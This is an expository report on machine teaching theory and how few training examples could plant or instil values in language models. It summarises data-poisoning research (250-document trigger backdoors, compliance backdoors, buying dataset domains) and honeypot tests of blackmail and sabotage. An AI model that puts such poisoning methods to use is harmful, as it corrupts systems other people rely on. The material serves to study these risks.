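# How few training examples can change a learner's values, in machine teaching theory and in experiments on language models

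## What is being counted, and for whom

Machine teaching is a branch of computer science that studies how to choose training data, usually as few examples as possible, so that a learning algorithm produces a model specified in advance. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, called this an inverse problem to machine learning, which usually starts with a set of examples and looks for the best model an algorithm can extract from them. Zhu posed machine teaching as the search for an optimal training set, given the algorithm and the target model.

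The teacher is whoever chooses the examples. The learner is the algorithm that turns them into a model, and the target is the model, rule or value that the teacher wants the learner to end up with.

Teaching by example sounds like a detour for someone who has the target in hand, but often there is no other way in. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the case of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock, cannot copy that knowledge into a student's head, and so picks rock samples to show. Their other case is a spammer. The spammer cannot edit the victim's mail filter, but if the filter keeps adjusting to incoming mail, carefully designed messages can drag its threshold to where spam gets through. The same mathematics covers both cases. In one of its forms the teacher's problem reads:

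minimise cost(D), subject to risk(A(D)) ≤ ε

Here D is the training set, A is the learner and A(D) is the model it produces. The risk measures how far that model falls short of the target, and ε is the largest risk the teacher will accept. When the cost is the number of examples and the learner must reach the target exactly, the minimum cost is the teaching dimension, the size of the smallest training set that singles out the target. Zhu and colleagues point out that the cost can instead be something like the effort an example demands of a human student.

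Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their behaviour from training data, so the teacher's problem applies to their values too. One question is how few examples an attacker needs to plant a goal in a model that somebody else is training. Another is how few a well-meaning designer needs to give a model a value, such as honesty, that holds up in use. Researchers have published figures relevant to both questions, but the figures are hard to compare because they come from different stages of training, use different units and rely on different tests of success.

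### The stages of training, and who can add to the data

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in general text, much of it from the web. After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called an update.

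*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. Public figures for commercial models are vaguer. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include web crawls, code repositories, licensed collections, text written by other models, and chats from users who allow it.

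A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on sample conversations containing the answers an assistant should give. This is still next-token prediction, but on far less data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo recipe, using 2.1 million such examples and then 150,000 pairs of answers, from which the model learns to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all of Olmo 3's training after the base model, including reinforcement learning, used 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, another open model, the ratio is about 0.5%.

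In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a math problem, or from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The teacher supplies only the prompts and the scoring method.

Synthetic document training is a newer method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents that language models had written to resemble ordinary pretraining text, then fine-tuned it on dialogues. Some of the documents discuss the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, and others are stories about AIs that behave well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained at the same stage on documents about a model's specification,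 the developer's written account of how the model should behave.

The designer can add data at any of these stages, but an attacker has to find a way in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one for pretraining. Publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning and preference data often come from many people outside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, and any such workforce could in principle include a saboteur. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, make the same point about contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less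 closely than that of the web route. Synthetic documents are harder to reach from outside because the developer generates them in house, so an attacker would presumably have to corrupt the model that writes them.

### What it means for a model to have a value

In this report, a value is a disposition to prefer some acts or outcomes to others, and the evidence for it is behaviour in situations that were absent from training. If a model gives honest answers to fifty questions because its training set contained those answers, this shows only that it memorised them. The definition does not depend on whether the model experiences anything.

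Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, similarly define a language model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in its subjective judgments across diverse contexts. But when they asked two leading models the same subjective questions five times each, with the randomness of the output turned down, more than half of the questions drew inconsistent answers. The task, picking an emoji for a tweet, was hardly a moral one, but they rightly concluded that one answer is weak evidence of a preference. For the main study they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treated each model's values as a distribution. Experiments on planted or instilled values likewise report rates.

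Asking a model what it values is easier than observing its choices, but the answers can be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows from economics the distinction between stated preferences, the principles a model voices when asked in general terms, and revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that early work on models' values relied on survey questions, and that researchers have since turned to observing choices because the two often diverge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models did certain things under varying conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user pushed back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged +0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no relation. Showing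 a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself did just as well. Models also put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for a generic agent. In a survey, a training method would therefore look successful even if it changed only what a model says about itself.

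So experimenters count acts. Studies of attacks usually measure a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model switches. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy measure whether the backdoor stays hidden. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model does not switch, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a phrase that resembles the trigger. Switching to German is a behaviour well short of a value. The same researchers also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, which is closer to one.

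For the designer, the usual figure is a misalignment rate, the share of test scenarios in which the model takes a harmful option. Kutasov and colleagues used honeypots, fictional situations that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The meaning of the rate depends heavily on how different the test is from the training data. When they trained on scenarios built like the honeypots, the rate on the honeypots fell, but there was no matching improvement in a separate automated audit. By the definition above, the lower honeypot rate alone would not establish that the model had acquired a value.

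### Four ways to measure the same data

Published figures for "how few examples" use at least four different measures: the number of distinct examples, the number of tokens in them, the number of updates that include them, and their share of the dataset. Some invented figures show how one of these can be small while another is large.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 1 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, for a total of 250,000 updates. An attacker scatters 500 documents of 2,000 tokens each through the corpus. A second attacker writes 10 documents of the same length and inserts 50 copies of each. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 dialogues of 500 tokens each and nothing else, in one pass with batches of 50.

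| Invented dataset | Distinct examples | Tokens processed | Updates that include them | Share of that stage's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 web documents | 500 | 1 million | about 500 | 0.0001% |
| 10 web documents, 50 copies each | 10 | 1 million | about 500 | 0.0001% |
| 2,000 dialogues | 2,000 | 1 million | 40 | 100% |

The three sets contain the same number of tokens. The dialogues have the most distinct examples, 200 times as many as the second attacker's set, but the fewest updates. The figures in the last column depend on the denominator. As a share of everything the model has ever trained on, the dialogues also come to about 0.0001%.

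Updates also aren't equivalent to one another. A poisoned document in this pretraining run makes up one two-thousandth of its batch, and the other tokens move the parameters in other directions, whereas every token in the fine-tuning batches comes from the designer. If the developer went through the dialogues three times, the run would make 120 updates and process 3 million tokens with no new examples. Such repetition is routine. Ettinger and colleagues note that a training mix may repeat documents from the underlying pool.

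Real figures have the same ambiguity. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, a twentyfold difference in percentage for identical work by the attacker. The researchers also suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters in its own right. Kutasov and colleagues often report only tokens. Where they give both units, one set of about 10,000 transcripts contains 30 million tokens, making it about 40 times as large as the 250 documents by number of examples and about 70 times as large by tokens.

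Even the number of distinct examples is ambiguous. All 250 documents followed one template (ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens), so they arguably count as a single example with varied filler. Counting is harder still in reinforcement learning, because one prompt can yield many answers and the teacher wrote none of them. For that stage, researchers need to specify whether they are counting prompts, answers or scores.

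### Where the attacker and the designer stand

An attacker who poisons data controls only part of the training set. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of examples at will. The clean examples, which the attacker did not write, stay in the training set, and an attacker who plants web pages cannot choose the order in which the model trains on them. The attacker's part can still be large in absolute terms. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or roughly 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. In a corpus as big as Olmo 3's, 0.27% would be about 16 billion tokens.

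The designer chooses the whole fine-tuning set, its order, the number of passes and the size of each update, and can discard a model that turns out badly and start again. The designer has less control over pretraining, because 10 trillion tokens are too many for anyone to read. Anthropic describes removing duplicates and filtering with automatic classifiers.

The two also differ in what they know about the learner. Zhu and colleagues arrange teachers along a scale, from those who face a clear box and know the learner's algorithm, settings and starting point, to those who face a black box and can only feed it data and see how well the result matches the target. Someone who plants web pages for a future commercial model is near the black-box end, may not be able to inspect the result before release, and would have to practise on other models. The designer has the code, the data and the parameters,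 which would be enough to calculate the best training set for a simple learner. Nobody can do that calculation for a language model, and in practice designers work much as a black-box teacher would, training on one version of the data, testing, and revising. Kutasov and colleagues describe going through many variants of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work.

The attacker and the designer also have different standards for success. The typical backdoor attacker needs one behaviour in one circumstance, with everything else left alone so that nobody notices, and can easily test for that behaviour by inserting the trigger. The designer needs good behaviour everywhere, including in situations no one has thought of, and, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, cannot list them all and train on each. Nor can the designer test them all. If a model takes the harmful option in none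 of 300 independent scenarios, the true rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and the result gives no bound for scenarios of other kinds.

These contrasts describe typical cases, and some attackers and designers do not fit them. A hostile customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's public service chooses the entire fine-tuning set, as a designer does. An attacker might want a broad change of character with no trigger, and would then have to make it hold everywhere, as a designer must. A designer who only wants a model to refuse one kind of request has a task almost as narrow as planting a backdoor.

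## The smallest training set that singles out one hypothesis

The classical model of machine teaching assumes a very simple learner that starts with a complete list of hypotheses, discards each one that disagrees with an example, and has learned the target when only the target remains. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, developed this model independently.

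A hypothesis h gives every possible input x a label h(x), either positive or negative. H is the class of all hypotheses on the learner's list, and the training set D consists of labelled examples (x, y). A hypothesis is consistent with D if it gives every input in D the label that D gives it. The version space is the set of hypotheses that are still consistent:

V(D) = {h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D}

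D is a teaching set for a target t if V(D) = {t}, so that the target survives and nothing else does. The teaching dimension comes in two forms, one for a single target and one for the whole class:

TD(t, H) = the size of the smallest D with V(D) = {t}

TD(H) = the largest TD(t, H) over all t in H

Shinohara and Miyano called a teaching set a "key". Such a set works on any learner that only picks hypotheses consistent with the examples, regardless of how it would choose among several, because only one hypothesis is consistent.

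*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives a small example. The inputs are the integers from 1 to 10, and each hypothesis is a threshold that labels integers below it negative and the rest positive. There are eleven thresholds, from 1 (everything is positive) to 11 (everything is negative). To teach threshold 9, the teacher shows (8, negative), which eliminates thresholds 1 to 8, and (9, positive), which eliminates 10 and 11.

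One example would not have been enough. A positive label on x leaves all the thresholds from 1 to x, and a negative label leaves all those from x + 1 to 11. The only examples that leave a single threshold on their own are (1, positive), which leaves threshold 1, and (10, negative), which leaves threshold 11. The teaching dimension is 1 for these two thresholds, 2 for the nine between them, and therefore 2 for the class. It would still be 2 for the class with a million integers instead of ten.

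### Random examples, questions and teaching

Now suppose the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, and the learner may get a small share ε of inputs wrong. Zhu compares three ways to reach that level of accuracy.

If the examples arrive at random, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. That gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n examples, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reach error ε. An active learner, which picks an input and asks for its label, can always ask about the middle of the gap. Each answer halves the gap, so about log₂(1/ε) questions are enough. A teacher needs only two examples however small ε is, one just below the threshold and one just above it. For an error of one in a thousand, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples, about 10 questions, or 2 examples from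 a teacher.

The teacher has this advantage only because they already know the threshold. Asking questions can never beat teaching in this model because, as Goldman and Kearns observe, any questions and answers that identify the target are themselves a teaching set that a teacher could have presented.

Two examples can locate a threshold on a continuous line to any desired precision, but no finite number can identify it exactly, because an interval of thresholds always remains consistent with the examples. Liu and Zhu point out that a learner that picks the midpoint between the two examples, as some loss-minimising learners do, can learn the exact threshold from them.

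People are not version-space learners either, and they seem to gain less from an optimised training set. Zhu reports an experiment by Patil and colleagues in which people learned to sort items by which side of a boundary they fell on. Those who trained on a set optimised for a model of human memory scored 72.5% on the test, against 69.8% for those who trained on random examples.

Some large classes of rules can still be taught with very few examples. Take a rule that permits an assistant to share a file only if certain conditions all hold, such as the owner's consent. If there are 20 possible conditions and any subset of them might be required, there are 2²⁰ possible rules, just over a million. Goldman and Kearns prove that a rule with r required conditions out of n has a teaching dimension of r + 1, or n if that is smaller. A rule with three required conditions therefore takes four examples.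 One shows a permitted case in which only those three conditions hold, which proves that the other 17 are unnecessary. Each of the other examples shows a forbidden case that differs from the permitted one only in missing one of the three conditions, which proves that the missing condition is required.

### A simple class in which one target needs every example

A class that looks even simpler can require an example for every input. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a class on m inputs that consists of the empty set, which labels every input negative, and the m one-element sets, each of which labels one input positive and the rest negative. A one-element set can be singled out with one example, its positive input. But the empty set needs all m inputs, because all its examples are negative and each rules out only one of the one-element sets.

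No class of this size needs more examples. Goldman and Kearns note that |H| − 1 are always enough, since one example can eliminate each rival. They also prove that whenever a class needs this many, removing one particular hypothesis leaves a class in which every hypothesis can be taught with a single example.

To apply this class to values, suppose each input is a situation in which a model could lie, and a positive label means that it does. The empty set is then the rule "never lie", and each one-element set is the rule "lie only in this situation". With 1,000 situations, an attacker can teach one particular lie with one example, but a designer needs 1,000 examples to teach the model never to lie. The designer needs so many because the learner does not favour a rule with no exceptions over a rule with one.

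### Learners that expect help or have preferences

A less literal learner could reason about the teacher. If the target were a one-element set, a helpful teacher would have shown its positive input, so a teacher who shows nothing must mean the empty set. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) describes recursive teaching, which turns this reasoning into a procedure. The first layer contains the hypotheses with the smallest teaching sets. Teacher and learner set these aside, work out the teaching sets again for the remaining hypotheses, and put those that now have the smallest teaching sets in the second layer. They repeat this until no hypotheses are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in any layer.

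In the class above, the one-element sets form the first layer and need one example each. Once they are removed, only the empty set remains. It needs no examples, so the count for the class drops from m to 1.

Removing the hypotheses that need the fewest examples can reduce the number needed for others, which can then be removed in turn. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) gives an example with 13 hypotheses on five inputs, where the hardest target classically needs all five examples. One hypothesis needs a single example and is removed first. Three that need two examples each are removed next, after which another hypothesis needs one example instead of four. Once that hypothesis is removed too, the remaining eight need three examples each, so the recursive teaching dimension is 3.

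In preference-based teaching, the learner follows a ranking of the hypotheses instead of reasoning about the teacher. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) defines a learner that picks the hypothesis it most prefers among those consistent with the examples. The teacher then has to eliminate only the rivals that the learner does not rank below the target. The ranking may leave some pairs unranked, but it cannot contain cycles. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest target under the best possible ranking. For the one-element sets and the empty set, that ranking puts the empty set on top, so the empty set needs no examples and each one-element set still needs one.

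The recursive and preference-based teaching dimensions are equal on finite classes, as Gao and colleagues show, but can differ greatly on infinite ones. One such infinite class contains the intervals from 0 to a, for every a below 1. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, the single example (a, positive) teaches the interval ending at a, because it rules out every shorter interval. Recursive teaching fails on this class because no interval has a finite teaching set, so the procedure cannot produce a first layer. Gao and colleagues also prove that preference-based teaching needs at most six examples for a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, however many dimensions the space has.

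These small numbers assume the best possible ranking, but a teacher usually has to work with the ranking the learner already has. If the learner ranks the empty set last, teaching the empty set again takes all m examples. In the case of the 1,000 situations, if the learner prefers rules without exceptions, the designer needs no examples and the attacker needs one. If it has the opposite preference, the designer still needs 1,000.

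### Ruling out a private code

One objection to these models is that if the learner may draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, the two could agree on a code beforehand. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe a simple one, in which the teacher and learner number the inputs and the hypotheses, and the teacher shows the first input to mean the first hypothesis, the second input to mean the second, and so on. Any class with enough inputs would then need only one example, so the number of examples would not measure how hard the class is to teach. Shinohara and Miyano use a code in one of their proofs. They number the hypotheses in binary and spell out the number with two agreed examples, one for 0 and the other for 1. With this code, about 20 examples can identify any one of a million hypotheses.

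Goldman and Kearns exclude codes by requiring the examples to work on every consistent learner, including one that does not have the code. This requirement also excludes the harmless preferences described in the last few paragraphs. Most later work uses a weaker condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The teacher's labels must be true of the target, and once the learner has reached the target from the teacher's examples, further true examples must not change its answer.

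The ten integers show how this condition rules out a code. Suppose teacher and learner agree that showing 1 means threshold 11, showing 2 means threshold 10, and so on down, always with the true label. Then (1, negative) means threshold 11 and (2, negative) means threshold 10. Both examples are true of both thresholds, so the code fails the condition, which would require a learner shown both examples to answer 11 and also 10. Preference-based teaching meets the condition because extra true examples can only eliminate rivals, which leaves the target as the learner's preferred hypothesis.

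Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that a teaching scheme satisfies the condition if and only if no two hypotheses clash. Two hypotheses clash when each is consistent with the other's teaching set. The smallest count any such scheme can achieve is the no-clash teaching dimension. In one of their examples, four inputs sit in a circle and each of the four hypotheses labels two neighbouring inputs positive. The classical and preference-based counts are both 2, but the teacher can avoid clashes with one example per hypothesis by showing the first input of the positive pair, going clockwise.

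This condition was never meant to address language, which is also a shared code. A document stating that an assistant should never lie gives the target rule directly, and a model that has already learned to read may not need a list of situations to illustrate it. Synthetic document training presumably relies on this ability. The theory's minimum counts apply to a teacher who shows how a rule works in particular cases, not to one who can state the rule in words.

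### How teaching relates to VC dimension

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a hypothesis that produces each possible labelling of those inputs. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For thresholds it is 1, because a single integer can have either label, but no threshold makes a smaller integer positive and a larger one negative. The number of random examples needed for error ε grows roughly as d/ε, which agrees with the 1/ε for thresholds.

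The classical teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. The class made up of the empty set and all one-element sets over m inputs has VC dimension 1, since no hypothesis labels two inputs positive, but its teaching dimension is m. Goldman and Kearns construct a class with the opposite gap. Each hypothesis has an input that it alone labels positive, so one example is enough to teach it. The class also has a few shared inputs, whose labels give each hypothesis's number in binary. With 1,024 hypotheses there are ten shared inputs, and the class shatters them, so the VC dimension is 10.

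Recursive teaching follows the VC dimension more closely. Mansouri and Zilles quote the best general bound:

RTD(H) ≤ 39.3752 d² − 3.6330 d

where RTD is the recursive teaching dimension. The bound is loose. At d = 1 it allows 35 examples, although Moran and colleagues report a proof that every finite class with VC dimension 1 has recursive teaching dimension 1. In the other direction, Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, notes a class whose recursive teaching dimension is at least 5/3 of its VC dimension. Simon lists as open whether some fixed multiple of d is always enough. For no-clash teaching, the multiple might be 1. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) proves this for one family of classes and describes the general question as still open. Progress has been quicker on the related problem of compressing a set of labelled examples into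 a few of them: Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, present an AI system's proof that roughly d² log² d examples always suffice.

For finite classes, a low VC dimension guarantees that a few well-chosen examples can single out one hypothesis, but only if the learner ranks the hypotheses in a suitable way.

### Five rules of conduct and four dilemmas

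An invented case shows how the counting would work for values. An assistant knows something, a person asks about it, and the assistant can tell or withhold. The learner's list contains five rules:

- Candour: always tell.
- Kindness: tell, unless the truth would distress the person asking.
- Confidentiality: tell, unless somebody confided it in secret.
- Safety: tell, unless somebody could get physically hurt as a result.
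- Obedience: tell, unless the employer has ordered silence.

The teacher has four dilemmas. In the first, a beginner who has written a bad novel asks whether it is any good. In the second, a woman asks what her sister thinks of her, and the sister has confided something hurtful. In the third, a journalist asks about an unannounced product that an engineer mentioned in confidence and that the employer has ordered staff not to discuss. In the fourth, a furious man asks for his former partner's address, which is in the public phone book.

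Håvardstun, Kratochvíl and colleagues (2024), in *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching*, write a class of hypotheses as a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each input. The five rules look like this:

| Rule | 1. Novel | 2. Sister | 3. Product | 4. Address | A smallest teaching set | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | tell | tell | tell | tell | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
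| Kindness | withhold | withhold | tell | tell | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | tell | withhold | withhold | tell | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Safety | tell | tell | tell | withhold | 4 | 1 |
| Obedience | tell | tell | withhold | tell | 2 and 3 | 2 |

Kindness is the only rule that withholds the truth about the novel, so that verdict alone identifies it. The verdict on the address alone identifies Safety. Confidentiality and Obedience each need two examples, the product news and the sister's remark. Both rules withhold the product news, but Obedience passes on the remark and Confidentiality does not. Candour needs three examples. Only the address separates it from Safety and only the product news separates it from Obedience, but neither separates it from Kindness, which takes a third. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 3.

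Goldman and Kearns show that finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each dilemma covers the rival rules it eliminates, and the teacher wants the fewest dilemmas that together cover every rival. This is easy to do by hand with five rules, but the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known for long lists of rules. A teacher who always chooses the dilemma that eliminates the most remaining rivals still gets a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

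The number of examples needed also depends on which dilemmas are available. Suppose the teacher could add a fifth dilemma that triggers all four exceptions at once, such as one about a secret that the employer has ordered kept, that would distress the person asking and that could get somebody hurt. The verdict "tell" in that case would teach Candour by itself. The most efficient example for teaching a rule without exceptions is one where every candidate exception applies.

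Ranking the rules can reduce the number of examples needed here too. If the learner ranks Candour first, then Obedience, then Confidentiality, with the other two last, Candour needs no examples and every other rule needs one. If it ranks Candour last, Candour still needs three. The recursive procedure also reduces the count for the class to one, but it makes Obedience the rule the learner adopts before seeing any examples. This default results purely from the counting and is not an argument for obedience.

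The exercise assumes that the teacher knows every rule on the learner's list. Suppose the list has a sixth rule, "tell, unless the truth would embarrass the assistant's developer", and none of the four dilemmas involves such a truth. The sixth rule then gives the same verdicts as Candour on all four. A teacher unaware of it would show dilemmas 2, 3 and 4 and stop, with two rules still in the version space. The learner's answers to the four dilemmas would not reveal the mistake.

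The exercise also assumes a learner that permanently discards any rule that conflicts with an example. If Candour's teaching set included one wrong label, "withhold" for the novel, no rule on the list would fit all the verdicts, and the version space would be empty. A language model's training doesn't work through an explicit list of rules. An update on one example makes some answers more probable and others less so without eliminating any. Showing the same example again can therefore change a language model, whereas it has no effect on a version-space learner.

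## How the learner's prior sets the number of examples

Most practical learning algorithms search a continuous range of models rather than crossing hypotheses off a list. They look for the model that minimises the sum of a loss, which measures errors on the examples, and a penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a default. The default and the strength of the penalty make up the learner's prior, which is what it favours before it sees the teacher's examples.

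Liu and Zhu counted the examples that such learners need. One of them, the support vector machine, is a standard classifier that puts its boundary midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. It can therefore learn an exact threshold on a continuous line from two examples, even though the classical teaching dimension for this task is infinite. In *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute the infinite count to the assumptions that the version-space learner treats all consistent hypotheses equally and that some hypothesis fits every example. A learner that minimises loss plus a penalty needs neither assumption.

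### Balancing the examples against the penalty

Suppose an assistant decides whether to share information by weighing the benefit to the person asking against the harm to others. Each situation x is a pair of numbers, its benefit and its harm, both measured relative to a typical case, so either can be negative. The model θ has one weight for each number. A situation's score, x·θ, is the sum of each number times its weight. A positive score means "tell" and a negative one means "withhold". The target θ* is (3, −4), so harm counts for somewhat more than benefit.

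The learner picks the θ that minimises

loss(x₁·θ, y₁) + … + loss(xₙ·θ, yₙ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here y is the label, λ is the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The target's length is 5. With no examples, the learner sets both weights to zero.

At the minimum, no small change in the weights can reduce the sum, so the pull of the examples must exactly balance the pull of the penalty. For the learner to settle on θ*, the examples must satisfy

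g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ = λθ*

where g is the rate at which the loss on an example falls as its score rises. Taking the inner product of both sides with θ* turns this into a statement about single numbers:

g₁s₁ + … + gₙsₙ = λ‖θ*‖²

where s is the score that the target gives an example. With λ = 1, the right-hand side is 25. The minimum number of examples therefore depends on how much a single example can contribute to the left-hand side.

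In a support vector machine, labels are +1 for "tell" and −1 for "withhold", and the loss is 1 − y(x·θ), or zero if that is negative. A "tell" example pulls on θ with full strength while its score x·θ is below 1 and stops pulling once the score exceeds 1. Each example of either kind can therefore contribute at most 1 to λ‖θ*‖², so the learner needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, which is 25 in this case.

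Twenty-five examples are also enough. Liu and Zhu's teaching set consists of identical copies of one example, here the situation (0.12, −0.16) with the label "tell". Each copy moves the weights by (0.12, −0.16), so 25 copies move them by (3, −4). A target twice as long would need 100 copies, because the number of copies grows with the square of the target's length.

Logistic regression, another common classifier, has a loss that falls smoothly and never reaches zero. Each example can contribute at most about 0.2785 to the sum, so teaching the same target takes 90 examples.

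Ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a verdict, needs only one example. Its loss is half the squared difference between score and label, so the pull grows with the error and has no upper limit. The teacher can show the situation (3, −4) with the label 26. The target would score it 25, and the extra 1 cancels the penalty. With the true label, the learner would stop at about 96% of the target weights. The inflated label breaks the first half of the rule against private codes, which requires the teacher's labels to be true of the target. Liu and Zhu point out that ridge regression also breaks the second half, since adding more true examples would generally change the learned model.

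The support vector machine needs 25 copies of the example to learn the exact weights, but its verdict depends only on whether the score is positive or negative. After one copy, the learner's weights are (0.12, −0.16), which have the same ratio as the target's and give the same verdict in every situation. Liu and Zhu therefore put the teaching dimension of the decision boundary at 1 for both classifiers. The other 24 copies only make the weights larger, which matters if clean examples push them in the opposite direction. Tests that count a model's acts come closer to measuring the boundary than the exact weights.

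### When the count grows with the number of parameters

None of these counts depends on the number of parameters. A target with 10,000 weights of 0.05 each also has length 5, so it takes 25 examples with a support vector machine. A learner with 10,000 weights has a VC dimension thousands of times higher than one with two weights.

This independence holds only if the penalty covers every parameter. Liu and Zhu prove a second lower bound:

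number of examples ≥ (number of parameters the penalty leaves out) + 1

The extra 1 drops out if the target's penalised parameters are all zero. The bound holds because, if the penalty ignores some direction in weight space and no example tests it, the weights can change along that direction without affecting the loss or the penalty, so many models tie for the minimum. With 1,000 parameters, the bound is 1 if the penalty covers all of them and 11 if it covers 990.

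The unpenalised parameter is usually the offset, a constant added to every score that makes the learner lean towards "tell" or "withhold" in general. The table gives Liu and Zhu's counts for λ = 1 and weights of length 5.

| Learner | Exact parameters, no offset | Exact parameters, with offset | Decision boundary, no offset | Decision boundary, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
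| Support vector machine | 25 | 25 or 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 90 | 1 | 2 |

If the learner has no penalty, the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of parameters. Kumar and colleagues prove this for the perceptron, a linear classifier that incurs no loss on examples it classifies correctly. Their teaching set for d parameters has d + 1 examples. All but one lie exactly on the target's boundary and together rule out every direction except the target's, and the last one shows which side is positive. They give a worked set of four examples for three parameters.

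The number of parameters can also affect the number of examples by making the target longer. If each of 10,000 weights has to be 1 instead of 0.05, the target's squared length is 10,000, and the support vector machine needs 10,000 examples. A large model can be taught with few examples only when the target lies close to the default.

Liu and Zhu set the learner's default weights to zero, but the same balance condition applies if the penalty measures distance from a different default. In the earlier support vector machine example with λ = 1, each training example can shift the weights by at most 1/25 of the target θ*. If the default is already at 80% of the target weights, the learner needs 5 examples to cover the remaining 20%. It needs none if the default is the target itself, and 50 if the default is the opposite of the target, (−3, 4).

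### Bayesian learners and the log-odds formula

A Bayesian learner states its prior openly, as a probability for each hypothesis, and multiplies these probabilities by how well each hypothesis predicts the examples. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, assumes a teacher who knows both the prior and the learner's way of updating. The teacher minimises

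−log p(θ* | D) + effort(D)

The first term is small when the learner gives the target a high probability after seeing the training set D. The second measures the effort of teaching with those examples. Classical teaching is a special case in which all hypotheses start out equally probable and a single wrong prediction reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero.

With one target and one rival, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for the count. Suppose the prior odds against the target are B to 1, and each example is k times as probable under the target as under the rival. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the target by k, so after n examples

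odds for the target = kⁿ / B

To reach odds of c to 1, the teacher needs

n ≥ (log B + log c) / log k

For even odds, log c is zero, so the number of examples is the log of the prior odds divided by log k, the evidence per example.

If the prior odds are a million to one against the target and each example favours it four to one, reaching even odds takes log 1,000,000 / log 4 = 9.97 examples, which rounds up to 10. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in its favour takes 13.3, which rounds up to 14. The table shows how the count changes with the prior and with the strength of each example.

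| Prior odds | Even odds, examples favour target 4 to 1 | 99 to 1, examples favour target 4 to 1 | Even odds, examples favour target 1.1 to 1 | 99 to 1, examples favour target 1.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 for the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 4 | 0 | 49 |
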